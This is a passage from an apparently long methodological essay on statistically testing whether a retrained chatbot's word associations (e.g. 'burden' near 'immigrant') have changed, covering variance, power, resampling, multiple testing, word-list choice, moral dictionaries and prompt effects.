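Collecting more answers to each prompt shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

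It also helps to give both versions the same prompts. If a question about hospital budgets leads both to use "burden", taking the difference prompt by prompt cancels much of the question's effect. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions. If the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per question, two models that each solve about half the questions must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance. With pairing and several answers per question, 2 to 4 points are enough. In most of the tests Wang examined, randomness in the answers added more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did. That may not hold for word counts, which depend heavily on what a prompt is about.

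Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are, reduces the variation between repeated answers. At the lowest setting the computer always takes the most probable token, so the answers are nearly identical. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless that setting is itself being studied, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make questions differ more from one another. For example, if "strain" has a probability of 51% at some point in an answer and "burden" 49%, "burden" never appears there at the lowest temperature, but a tiny change in retraining could make it appear every time.

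Training is also random, so two runs on the same data with different random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices) produce slightly different models. A developer can ignore this when only checking whether a new chatbot differs from an old one. It matters a great deal when attributing the difference to the new training data, because a single retrained chatbot is a sample of one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, repeated a few training runs with a second seed to check whether the seed affected the results, which agreed within their margins of error.

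### The uncertainty in a rise from 20 to 32

Over 400 independent mentions, a chatbot with a true rate of 5% would produce between 12 and 28 pairs about 95% of the time, so it would rarely reach 32. But the 5% is itself an estimate from one sample, so a fair comparison has to allow for chance in both counts. Both versions might have a true rate of 6.5%, which would typically give 26 pairs, and then 20 and 32 would each be only about 1.2 standard deviations away.

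The log odds ratio does this. Here it compares the new version's mentions of "immigrant" with the old version's:

log odds ratio = ln [ (32 ÷ 368) ÷ (20 ÷ 380) ] = 0.50

standard error = √( 1/32 + 1/368 + 1/20 + 1/380 ) = 0.29

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Valentini and colleagues use the same formula to compare a word's rate near female and male words. As with PMI, nearly all of the uncertainty (94% of the variance) comes from the small number of pairs.

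A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.07 to 1.08. The odds that the new version puts "burden" near "immigrant" could therefore be anywhere from 7% lower to almost three times as high. The interval includes zero, so a rise of 60% is compatible with no change.

The log-likelihood statistic leads to the same conclusion. It is 2.99 for the difference between the two versions' mentions, below the threshold of 3.84 that chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. Within each version, the statistic for the association between "immigrant" and "burden" is far above that threshold, at 33.2 and 53.7. There is strong evidence that both versions associate the words, but only weak evidence that the association changed.

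With so few mentions, the developer was unlikely to get a clear answer. Power is the probability that a study detects a change of a given size if the change is real. For the conventional 80% power, the true change must be 2.8 times its standard error, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus another 0.84 to reach significance four times out of five. For a rise from 5% to 8%, this takes about 1,080 mentions of "immigrant" per version. With 400, the power is only about 40%, so the developer would miss a real rise of this size about three times in five. The true odds ratio for this rise is 1.65, but the observed ratio must reach about 1.78 to be significant at this sample size, so any significant rise would overstate the true one.

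The 2.8 rule also gives the smallest change that the developer could reliably detect with a given number of mentions. With 400 mentions, that is a rise from 5% to a little over 10%. Miller recommends doing this calculation before running an evaluation, while the design can still be changed.

### Repetition within answers

All of these figures assume that the 400 mentions are independent, which is almost certainly false. An answer that describes immigrants as a burden in its first paragraph is likely to do so again later. A single use of "burden" can also count twice if it falls within five words of two mentions of "immigrant".

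*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme example from British fiction, comparing 203 texts by men with 206 by women. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's, a difference that is highly significant by a log-likelihood test (p < 0.0001). But all 408 occurrences come from a single text, and the difference is not significant by a test that counts texts instead of words (p = 0.78).

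Associations can be just as fragile. *Some Proposals towards a More Rigorous Corpus Linguistics* (Gries, 2006) reports that "fold" and "process" are more strongly associated with the imperative than "send", "leave" or "write", though all five verbs occur in it about equally often. Every imperative "fold" in the corpus comes from one file, and so does every imperative "process".

Repeated mentions within an answer inflate the variance by a factor that depends on how many there are and how strongly they are correlated. If the chatbot's 400 mentions came from 100 answers with four mentions each, and the correlation between mentions in the same answer were one-third, the factor would be 1 + (4 − 1) × ⅓ = 2. Doubling the variance raises the standard error from 0.29 to 0.42 and widens the interval to between −0.31 and 1.32. The developer would then need about 2,160 mentions per version instead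 of 1,080. The factor can be larger in practice. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which corresponds to a factor of about nine.

Instead of guessing the factor, a developer can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, a form of the method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
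2. For each prompt drawn, take all the answers that both versions gave to it.
3. Recompute the log odds ratio from those answers.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling whole prompts keeps each prompt's answers together, so the interval reflects any repetition among them and the versions stay paired. Kaplan resamples this way because each of its questions appears in six paraphrases, whose answers are not independent.

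Resampling does not make very small counts reliable. For words that occurred only 20 to 50 times in their texts, Lijffijt and colleagues found that two standard tests based on texts gave unreliable p-values in nearly half the cases. The bootstrap did best but still failed in some cases. The chatbot example has 52 pairs across both versions, just above that range.

Linguists also describe the repetition directly, with measures of dispersion, which show how evenly a word is spread over a collection. "HIV", "keeper" and "lively" each occur about 16 times per million words in the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English from the late twentieth century. Gries reports that their dispersion is 0.56, 0.87 and 0.92, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. "HIV" has the lowest value because it is concentrated in fewer parts of the collection. *How to use statistics in quantitative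 corpus analysis* points out that a word's frequency is an average and needs a measure of spread beside it.

Another measure, used by Lijffijt and colleagues, runs in the opposite direction. It compares each text's share of the whole collection, s, with its share of the word's occurrences, v:

DP = ½ × Σ | s − v |

A DP of 0 means that every text has its proportional share, and values near 1 mean that the word is concentrated in very little of the collection. The measure is less informative for rare pairs in short answers. If the chatbot's 1,000 answers were equally long, DP would be 0.98 when 20 answers contained one pair each and 0.999 when one answer contained all 20. It would be simpler and more useful to the developer to report how many answers contain the pair and how many times it occurs in the answer that uses it most.

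### Testing many words at once

Developers rarely test just one word. If they test 200 words near "immigrant" at the 5% significance level, they should expect about 10 significant differences even if retraining changed nothing, and "burden" might be one of them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 words, each needs a p-value below 0.00025, which raises the log-likelihood threshold from 3.84 to about 13.4. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it will miss many real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/200 of 5%, the second with 2/200 of 5%, and so on. It then accepts every difference up to the last one that passes. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted differences are false alarms.

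Valentini and colleagues tested the gender bias of occupations in Wikipedia in two ways, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to both. Most occupations were significantly biased under the log odds ratio test. Only two were under a permutation test, which shuffles words between the female and male lists and measures how often the shuffled lists give as large a bias. Valentini and colleagues attribute the gap to the permutation test's low power, since each list has only eight words. That probably explains part of it, but the log odds ratio test may also have marked too many occupations as biased, because it treats every co-occurrence in Wikipedia as independent.

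No correction helps if the developer notices "burden" while reading the answers and then reports a test of that word alone. Anyone with access to the model can avoid this problem by choosing the words from one set of answers and testing them on a new set. Kaplan similarly wrote new questions for two areas that had stood out in a preliminary run, and in one of them an initial drop of about 18 percentage points shrank to 12.

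Comparing many models creates the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluation statistics, re-analysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant after correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method from two models to any number. A developer who tests every checkpoint of a training run for value shifts also needs this kind of analysis.

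### Kilgarriff's argument

The linguist Adam Kilgarriff raised a more basic objection to such tests in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* (2005). People choose words for a purpose, so nothing in language is exactly unrelated. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two things were exactly unrelated, so it can show only whether the researcher has collected enough data. Kilgarriff compares this to looking for a link between supermarket purchases of cat food and shoe polish. A thousand shopping trips would show no connection, but a billion almost certainly would, because richer people or Saturday shoppers probably buy slightly more or less of both.

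Kilgarriff took 820 long texts from the British National Corpus and randomly assigned half of them to each of two collections. For each word, he computed a term from the chi-squared test that should average 0.5 if individual words, rather than whole texts, had been assigned at random. For the ten most common words, it averaged 18.76. Most of the common words showed statistically significant differences between the two collections, even though the texts had been assigned at random.

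Kilgarriff's experiment combines two problems that have different solutions. First, a hypothesis of exactly no difference is practically never true. Second, the chi-squared test assumes that words were assigned at random one by one, but Kilgarriff assigned whole texts. Better null models can solve the second problem. Lijffijt and colleagues ran 500 random splits of their fiction texts and checked six tests on 3,302 words. With a sound test, p-values from random splits should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Log-likelihood failed this check for 65% of the words, including the most frequent ones. The bootstrap test, which resamples whole texts, failed for 3.6%, all of them infrequent and poorly dispersed. Much of the apparent non-randomness of language in Kilgarriff's experiment therefore came from using words rather than texts as the unit of the test.

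Gries's 2005 reply addressed the other problem. As Lijffijt and colleagues summarise it, Gries recommended reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals, so that readers can see when a significant difference is negligible. Gries also defended the tests themselves in a 2010 mailing-list discussion, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, arguing that p-values sometimes do exactly what they should once researchers correct them for multiple testing. Another participant preferred to count a difference only if one frequency was more than twice the other. By that rule of thumb, the chatbot's rise from 5% to 8% would not count, however much text it appeared in.

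Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, agrees with Kilgarriff's conclusion but not his reasoning. A test requires only that the researcher choose the sample at random, so it doesn't matter that speakers choose their words deliberately. Evert (2006), in *How Random is a Corpus?*, had defended the tests on similar grounds by imagining a language as a library from which a linguist takes books at random. Koplenig replies that nobody can say what the library contains. Most conversations go unrecorded, and it is unclear whether a bestseller should count once or a million times. Whichever test is used, a p-value has no clear meaning without a defined population and a random sample from it.

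### When text is unlimited

Kilgarriff's argument applies fully to a language model, because a developer can generate as much text as the budget allows. Retraining adjusts a huge number of the model's internal settings, so the probability of "burden" near "immigrant" is very unlikely to stay exactly the same. Suppose the true rate went from 5.0% to 5.1%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 750,000 independent mentions per version. At the invented chatbot's rate of 400 mentions per 1,000 answers, that is nearly two million answers from each version, which is expensive but possible. The difference would be statistically significant but too small to matter.

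Koplenig's objection, by contrast, is much weaker here. For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, the population is all the answers the model could give, each with a definite probability, and the computer does draw from them at random. Evert's library exists in this case, and a developer can draw as many answers from it as necessary.

Miller treats questions (here, the prompts) as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, which is very close to the imaginary populations that Koplenig rejects. If the developer made up the 1,000 prompts, it is unclear what population they are a sample of. Drawing them at random from questions that real users have asked would give them a definite population. Otherwise, it is more honest to limit the conclusion to those 1,000 prompts.

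Generating more answers cannot fix a poor choice of prompts, and it can make the conclusion look more certain than it is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows this for confidence intervals that ignore the error from choices such as the wording of a prompt or the AI model that grades the answers. As the sample grows, these intervals narrow but the error from those choices stays the same size, so intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time contain it less and less often. In the paper's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

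Word counts avoid part of this error because they need no AI grader, and the choice of grader produced most of the variance in Messing's safety test. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, also needs no grader. About 80% of its variance came from differences between questions and less than 3% from the wording of the prompts. If word counts behave similarly, a large budget is best spent asking about many more topics rather than repeating the same 1,000 questions thousands of times.

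### Null tests and equivalence bounds

A null test checks how often the whole procedure gives false alarms. The developer samples the old chatbot twice and analyses the second sample as though it came from a new version, with the same words, windows and corrections. Any difference that appears is noise, because the true difference is zero. The test needs many such comparisons, since a 95% interval should exclude zero about 5% of the time even when nothing has changed. Kaplan ran the test on 40 models and configurations, and on one set of questions the intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40, or 5%. If they had excluded zero in 10, the standard errors would clearly have been too small, perhaps because the formula ignored repetition within answers.

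A null test accounts only for the sources of chance variation that differ between its two samples. If both samples use answers to the same prompts, the test captures the randomness of the answers but not of the choice of prompts. The developer could capture both by using a different random half of the prompts for each sample. To include the randomness of training, the developer would have to train two chatbots on the same data with different seeds and compare them.

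To support a claim that nothing changed, the developer needs an equivalence test. A non-significant result is not enough, even after a null test has been passed. The developer first chooses a margin, which is the largest change that would not matter. They then compute a 90% interval for the change and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, one for a rise and one for a fall, each at the 5% level.

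Kaplan also reports an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval, so readers can apply their own margins. For the rise from 20 to 32, with the variance doubled to account for repetition, the 90% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.19. The bound is therefore 1.19 in either direction, or a factor of 3.3 in the odds. Because the interval includes zero, the developer cannot claim that the chatbot changed, but the bound is too wide to give much assurance that it stayed the same.

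Ruling out a meaningful change takes a lot of text. Even if exactly 5% of mentions of "immigrant" had "burden" nearby in both versions, it would take about 2,300 independent mentions per version to rule out a change of more than 25% in the odds, and about 12,500 to rule out one of more than 10%. With very large samples, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. The rise from 5.0% to 5.1%, measured on 750,000 mentions per version, would have a 90% interval of roughly 1% to 3% higher odds, which excludes both no change and any change as large as 10%. The margin can't be derived from statistics alone, and a developer who sets it after seeing the counts can make almost any result look reassuring.

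## Which words stand for a value

Suppose a larger sample confirms that the retrained chatbot writes "burden" near "immigrant" more often than the old one did. To read this as lower regard for immigrants, the developer must still assume that "immigrant" stands for a group of people and "burden" for an attitude towards them. No single word expresses low regard, fairness or compassion, so every co-occurrence measure depends on two choices of words. The target words name the group or topic, and the attribute words, which the developer counts near them, should express the value.

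### Forms of a word

Grouping inflected forms under one lemma gives each count more data. If 14 of the 20 pairs before retraining contain "burden" and 6 contain "burdens", and the 32 pairs afterwards split into 22 and 10, the log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.35 for the singular and 0.52 for the plural, but 0.29 for the two together. Separate counts would also be arbitrary, since "a burden on the state" and "burdens on the state" express the same complaint. *The Lexicographical Legacy of John Sinclair* recalls that Sinclair, a pioneer of computer-based dictionaries, warned in 1987 that a million words of text are too few to separate a word's collocates (the words that accompany it more often than chance would give) from random neighbours, because a language may have several hundred thousand different words.

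Grouping related forms can hide differences in their collocates. Stubbs compares "persist" and "endure", verbs that often describe something unpleasant that lasts a long time. "Persistent" keeps that connotation and goes with "headaches", "bleeding" and "confusion". "Enduring" goes with "peace", "values" and "appeal". If software treated "enduring" as a form of "endure", a chatbot that began to write about immigrants' "enduring contribution" would seem to be writing more about their suffering.

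Other forms of a word have similar collocates. In a collection of 200 million words, "surgery" occurs within four words of 9% of the uses of "undergo" and 11% of the uses of "undergoing", so merging the two forms loses little information. A developer can count the forms separately in a trial sample, compare their collocates and merge only the forms whose collocates match.

Researchers in language teaching also disagree about what to count as one word. *The Lemma Dilemma* (Webb, 2021) reviews this debate. Some linguists argue that the lemma lacks a clear definition and that English gives a distorted picture of it. The choice of what to count matters more in a language with many inflections. A Spanish adjective usually has four forms and a verb has dozens, so counting each form separately would leave most forms with very few occurrences.

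### Words with several meanings

Counting "right" and "rights" together can hide a change. In another invented case, the old chatbot writes "rights" near "immigrant" 24 times, in phrases such as "immigrants' rights", and "right" 6 times, mostly meaning the political right. The new chatbot writes "rights" 12 times and "right" 18 times. The lemma count is 30 for both, although the new chatbot writes about immigrants' rights half as much.

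Labelling each word with its part of speech would remove "the right answer" and "right away". It would not separate "the right opposes the bill" from "a right to asylum", because "right" is a noun in both. Counting singulars and plurals separately would wrongly group "a right to asylum" with the political right. The developer has to count longer phrases, such as "right to", or sort the passages by reading them.

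Part-of-speech labels are more useful for "care". If the developer takes "care" as a sign of compassion, the count will rise when the chatbot writes more about immigrants' access to health care. Counting only the verb excludes "health care", "child care" and "care home". It still includes "immigrants who care for elderly patients", which may only describe a job, and "voters who don't care about immigrants", which describes the opposite of compassion.

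The meaning of "liberal" depends on the country. In American politics it usually means left of centre, while in much of Europe liberal parties favour free markets. A chatbot retrained on more European news might write "liberal" near "tax cuts" more often without any change in how it treats either. Naming a country in the prompt keeps the meaning roughly constant, and specific policies such as "rent control" are safer attribute words than political labels.

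### Groups with several names

A chatbot can refer to the same people as immigrants, migrants, newcomers or foreign-born workers, and retraining may change how often it uses each term. Imagine a new version that gives the same answers as the old one, except that it replaces "immigrant" with "newcomer" in 150 of the 400 mentions, none of them near "burden". The 20 pairs of "immigrant" and "burden" now fall among 250 mentions, so the rate rises from 5% to 8%, as in the original example, even though no sentence has become harsher.

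Pooling the names brings the rate back to 5%, but the names are not all equivalent. "Refugee" has a narrower legal meaning than "immigrant", and "illegal alien" is hostile whatever words surround it. The developer should report how often each name occurs as well as the pooled rate. A move from "undocumented immigrant" to "illegal alien" could be better evidence of a changed attitude than any of the words in the window around the name.

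Names for comparison groups should also match grammatically. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) compares "Christian" and "Muslim" with "Buddhist" rather than "Buddhism", and "woman" with "man" rather than "sir". People mostly use "sir" to address someone, so its neighbours would differ from those of "woman" for reasons that have little to do with gender.

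### Synonyms, phrases and windows

A single attribute word usually captures only part of a pattern. In Stubbs's figures for ordinary English, "goal" or "goals" occurs near 7% of the uses of "achieving", and adding "success", "aim", "results" and "objectives" raises the figure to 15%. For "ambitious", adding "project", "programme" and "scheme" to "plan" or "plans" raises it from 7% to 16%. The developer could add "strain", "drain" and "pressure" to "burden", though this would also count some irrelevant uses, such as "blood pressure".

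The meaning may also belong to a phrase instead of a word. Sinclair pursued this theme throughout his career, and Stubbs's 2008 tribute to him, *The Search for Units of Meaning*, takes its name from one of his article titles. "Back" is one of the hundred or so most frequent English lemmas, but it seldom refers to the part of the body. It is frequent because of phrases such as "the back of the house" and "behind her back". Similarly, "burden" appears in "burden of proof", which asylum applicants usually bear. A chatbot that explained asylum procedure more thoroughly would write "burden" near "immigrant" more often, so the developer should count "burden of proof" separately.

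Window size affects which of these words the count includes. In "Immigrants are, according to the minister, a heavy burden", "burden" is the eighth word after "immigrants", so a window of five words excludes it. A window of ten includes it, along with more accidental pairs. When the prompt fixes the subject, the whole text can serve as the window, as in the study of bedtime stories for sons and daughters.

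Most researchers also exclude words below a minimum count, because PMI is unstable for rare words. This can remove the most interesting changes. If "parasite" occurs 4 times in the old chatbot's answers and 12 times in the new one's, a minimum of 10 applied to each version separately excludes the word from the old version, so its use in the two versions can't be compared. Applying the minimum to the combined total of 16 keeps the word in both.

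### Where word lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven papers drew words from the text they were studying, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and five chose words by hand. A few used crowd workers, existing dictionaries or census data. Many papers combined several sources, and some gave no reason for their choice. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list for one paper.

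Some lists contained the stereotypes they were supposed to detect. One list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", so a text that mentioned someone's weight or age would score as describing an ugly person. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which guarantees an association with women. The "unpleasant" words in a widely used test include "poverty", "jail" and "cancer", so a sympathetic report on poverty in some group would count as saying something unpleasant about that group. A list of hostile words about immigrants would have the same fault if it included "border".

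Antoniak and Mimno then tested how much the choice of list affects a result. They trained embeddings on two sets of book reviews, one of romances and one of history and biography, and measured how close words for women were to unpleasant words in each, using six lists of female words from five earlier papers. The two genres hardly differed with some lists and differed greatly with others, so a researcher's conclusion about which genre portrays women more negatively could depend on which paper the list came from. Some of this variation is to be expected, since one list consisted of general words such as "woman" and "she", while another included words for particular kinds of women, such as "nanny" and "socialite".

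Lists for two groups can also be too similar to tell the groups apart. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the line between two lists and measured how far apart the lists' average ranks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lists of career and family words scored 0.93. The lists of Black and White Americans' surnames scored 0.05, partly because both included "Harris" and "Robinson". In tests with artificial lists of nouns from Wikipedia, the more similar two lists were, the less well a single line tended to represent the difference between them (a correlation of −0.67). Antoniak and Mimno reported similar trends in their other texts.

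Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the software from scratch and confirmed most of the results. The negative relationship held for Wikipedia and the *New York Times* but was almost absent or slightly positive in the book reviews, so even a rule about what makes a good pair of lists may not transfer to new text. The original paper and its author gave inconsistent figures for the minimum count, so the team had to guess it and ran the analysis with minimums of 0, 10 and 100. In some texts the names for Black and White people dropped out of the comparison because the trained embeddings did not contain them all.

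These experiments used embeddings, and some of the problems in them do not apply to counts within a window. But the choice of words matters just as much for counts. If half of the words on a hostility list are really about border policy, the count will partly measure border policy, however many answers the developer collects.

### Moral dictionaries

Researchers who want to measure values more broadly can use a ready-made moral dictionary. The best known come from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0, the second version of a dictionary compiled by experts, has 2,041 words, each with a score of 1 for a foundation's virtue, −1 for its vice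 or 0 if it is unrelated. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) has 3,270 words with graded scores.

A developer could count the dictionary's Care words near "immigrant" before and after retraining. Using an existing list saves the work of writing one and avoids suspicion that the developer chose the words to suit the result. But the counts don't show how a text uses those words. "Mother" is a moral word in version 2.0, so an answer about how an immigrant's mother can apply for a visa would count as containing moral language.

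The eMFD is more closely tied to human judgement. People annotated 2,995 news articles for moral content, and each word's score reflects how likely it is to appear where the annotators saw a given moral foundation. The score is therefore itself a kind of co-occurrence measure, between words and human judgements, and it can be influenced by the topics of the articles. For example, a neutral word that is common in crime reports will tend to score as a word about harm.

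Human readers are also an uncertain standard. Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral association graph*, used a collection of more than 30,000 tweets, each labelled by at least three people. They kept 9,759 tweets that no annotator had labelled "non-moral" and 2,651 that every annotator had labelled "non-moral". From a similar collection of more than 16,000 Reddit posts, they kept 3,925 and 3,208 respectively. The annotators apparently disagreed about more than half of the texts in each collection, so no dictionary can agree closely with every annotator. This counts only disagreement about whether a text had any moral content, not about which foundation it expressed.

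### Lists from word associations

Another way to avoid relying on one researcher's intuition is to ask many people which words they connect. In a word association test, participants read a cue such as "cigarette" and write down the first words that come to mind. The largest English collection has answers from about 90,000 people to more than 12,000 cues. The associations people report may not match the words that occur together in text.

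Ramezani and Xu score how moral a cue is with a simple fraction:

moral relevance = responses that are in the moral dictionary ÷ all responses

If 30 of 100 responses to "cigarette" were words such as "disgusting" or "bad", its score would be 0.3. These scores matched people's moral views on questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, better than every alternative tested except GPT-4. The method depends on the dictionary that defines which responses are moral, and the English-language participants came mainly from the United States and other English-speaking countries.

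Xiang and colleagues asked a small Llama model for associations to the same 12,000 cues, 100 times each, and built one network from its answers and one from people's. They gave 626 cues their scores from the Moral Foundations Dictionary and spread the scores along the links, so that "life" could acquire a moral score from "mother" by way of "birth". At each step, a word's score became

new score = α × (weighted sum of its neighbours' scores) + (1 − α) × starting score

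where α controls how far the scores spread. They then compared the results with the eMFD. Across all five foundations the correlation was 0.28 for the human network and 0.29 for Llama's. It was highest for Care, at 0.47 and 0.46, and lowest for Authority, at 0.19 and 0.25.

These correlations are modest for two resources meant to describe the same five foundations. A developer who switched from one to the other could easily get a different ranking of words, and possibly a different conclusion about the chatbot. The correlations are for single words, so they do not show how well a dictionary scores whole texts. Errors in individual words may cancel out over a long text, though errors caused by its topic will not.

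Association tests can also measure a model directly. Abramski and colleagues start from a word such as "woman" in a model's network, let "activation" spread along the links, and record how much of it reaches words such as "compassionate" or "forceful". A developer could run such a test on the old and new chatbots with identical cues, and it would be important to use the same temperature for both. Xiang and colleagues set Llama's temperature to 2.1, a very high value, to make its answers about as varied and consistent as people's. Adjusting each version in this way would remove some of the differences between them.

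### Fixed lists and many lists

A developer who fixes the word list before looking at the answers should also publish it in full, with the reason for each choice and the definition of the concept, as Antoniak and Mimno recommend. A fixed list can still be badly chosen, and it will miss any hostile expression that nobody anticipated.

Reporting results for many reasonable word lists shows how much the findings depend on the choice of words. With three sets of names for immigrants, four attribute lists, three window sizes and two ways of treating word forms, the developer has 72 versions of the analysis. If the association rises in 70 of them, the result does not depend on one convenient combination. However, all the analyses use the same answers, so they are not independent confirmations, and the uncertainty from sampling remains. The developer also has to decide which lists are reasonable,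 and adding poor ones can make a real change look fragile. As Antoniak and Mimno point out, permutation tests are no substitute for trying other lists, since they only rearrange the words already chosen.

Removing one word at a time can also show whether a change depends on a single word. Suppose ten hostile words together occur near "immigrant" 60 times before retraining and 75 times after. Without "burden", the totals are 40 and 43. "Burden" accounts for 12 of the 15 added occurrences, so the full list is hardly better evidence of greater hostility than "burden" alone.

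### Finding the expressions in the text

Instead of starting with attribute words, a researcher can search for whatever differs. Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, did this with Spanish stories by a Llama model. The prompts came in pairs, such as a story about Ana, a blind person with a work meeting, and one about Ana, a person with glasses who has the same meeting. The analysis has five steps:

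1. Reduce each word to its lemma, ignoring function words such as "the" and "of".
2. Group phrases that contain the same lemmas in any order, so that the Spanish for "faced several obstacles" and "obstacles that she had faced" count as one expression.
3. Remove expressions that refer to disability itself, such as "cane", and those below a minimum count. The minimum is 40 for single words and falls to 10 for phrases with four content words.
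4. Subtract each expression's PMI with the control stories from its PMI with the disability stories.
5. Add up the scores in each three-sentence passage, so that experts can read the highest-scoring passages and judge whether they are harmful.

Expressions such as "became an inspiration" and "anyone can overcome" were more typical of the stories about disabled people, while "shared laughs" and "enjoy the scenery" were more typical of the other stories. Desimone and Alonso Alemany see this as a familiar stereotype, in which disabled people exist to inspire everyone else. A list of hostile words would have missed this stereotype because words like "inspiration" are complimentary.

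Pooling rare phrases makes PMI more stable, but the method assumes that phrases with the same lemmas have similar meanings. Desimone and Alonso Alemany acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails. In English, the same rule would merge "immigrants help neighbours" with "neighbours help immigrants". It would also keep the synonyms "burden" and "drain" apart because they share no lemma.

The filter against chance differences is also weak. It discards scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.5 is about one standard deviation of the scores from random splits of the text. If those scores follow a bell curve, about a third of expressions with no real difference would pass. Four of the published expressions share the top score of 4.42, probably because most of them never occurred in the control stories and the method replaces infinite scores with the largest finite one.

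A developer could adapt the method to compare the old chatbot's answers with the new one's, using half of the prompts to find expressions and the other half to test them. The search would turn up every kind of difference, including changes of topic and favourite words such as "nuanced", so someone would still have to read the passages to see which express an attitude to immigrants.

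## How prompts shape the counts

People wrote old newspaper articles for their own reasons, so the words around "immigrant" would be the same if nobody had ever counted them. A developer who counts words in a chatbot's answers first has to write the prompts, and different prompts would produce different answers. Even with a well-chosen word list, the developer may be counting words that the prompts put there.

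### Routes from prompt to count

Prompts affect the counts most directly through repetition, because chatbots often begin by restating the question. Asked "Are immigrants a burden on the state?", a chatbot may start with "Whether immigrants are a burden on the state depends on the period studied." This adds one pairing of "immigrants" and "burden" to the count before the answer has taken a position.

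A prompt also sets the topic and the genre. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or with no stated task. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and the language of that reasoning changed with the task. The video scripts had the most distinctive vocabulary. Clichés were about half as common in the scripts and Reddit posts as in the news articles and the answers with no stated task. The answers with no stated task were written in formal, essay-like prose with more hedging than in any other setting, so they were not neutral text either.

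Models refuse to answer some prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, wording each question 30 ways. One Llama model refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality or abortion is, whatever the wording. Models tend to refuse the questions that reveal most about values, so the missing answers are not a random subset. If the retrained chatbot refuses the most hostile prompts about immigrants, its count for "burden" will probably fall even if all its other answers stay the same. A refusal such as "I can't generalise about immigrants" lowers the rate further, because it adds a mention of "immigrant" without "burden".

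Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make it less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because one model had refused the survey's wording, "How important is God". The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten. When they restored the original wording, it became the sixth least reliable.

Prompts also affect how long answers are. Suppose "burden" appears near 5% of mentions of "immigrant", independently each time. An answer with four mentions then has a 19% chance of containing the pair at least once, and an answer with eight has a 34% chance. The share of answers containing the pair will therefore rise substantially if a new version of the model writes longer answers. Reporting the rate per mention reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because a 50-word answer may have room only for a verdict, while a 500-word answer may also list the objections,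 where "burden" is most likely to appear.

### The same view with different counts

In a hypothetical case, 50 of the 1,000 prompts ask "Are immigrants a burden on the state?" Both versions of the chatbot express the same view in the same sentences, except that the old version restates the question in 5 of the 50 answers and the new one in 17.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of "immigrant" outside restated questions | 395 | 395 |
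| Those with "burden" nearby | 15 | 15 |
| Restated questions, each containing one pair | 5 | 17 |
| All mentions | 400 | 412 |
| All pairs | 20 | 32 |
| Pairs as a share of mentions | 5.0% | 7.8% |

Almost all of the rise from 5% to 8% comes from answers restating the question. PMI does not correct for this, because twelve more uses of "burden" hardly change the word's overall frequency, and PMI still rises by about 0.55 bits. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the versions do differ in how often they restate questions. A null test comparing two samples from the old version would also miss the problem, since both samples would restate questions equally often.

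The developer could delete every sentence that shares a run of four or more words with its prompt. In this example, that would leave 15 pairs in 395 mentions for both versions. But the rule would also delete "Immigrants are not a burden on the state", which answers the question. A simpler solution is to keep the attribute words out of the prompts, for example by asking "How do immigrants affect public finances?" If "burden" then appears, the chatbot has supplied the word itself.

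### Measured values and irrelevant context

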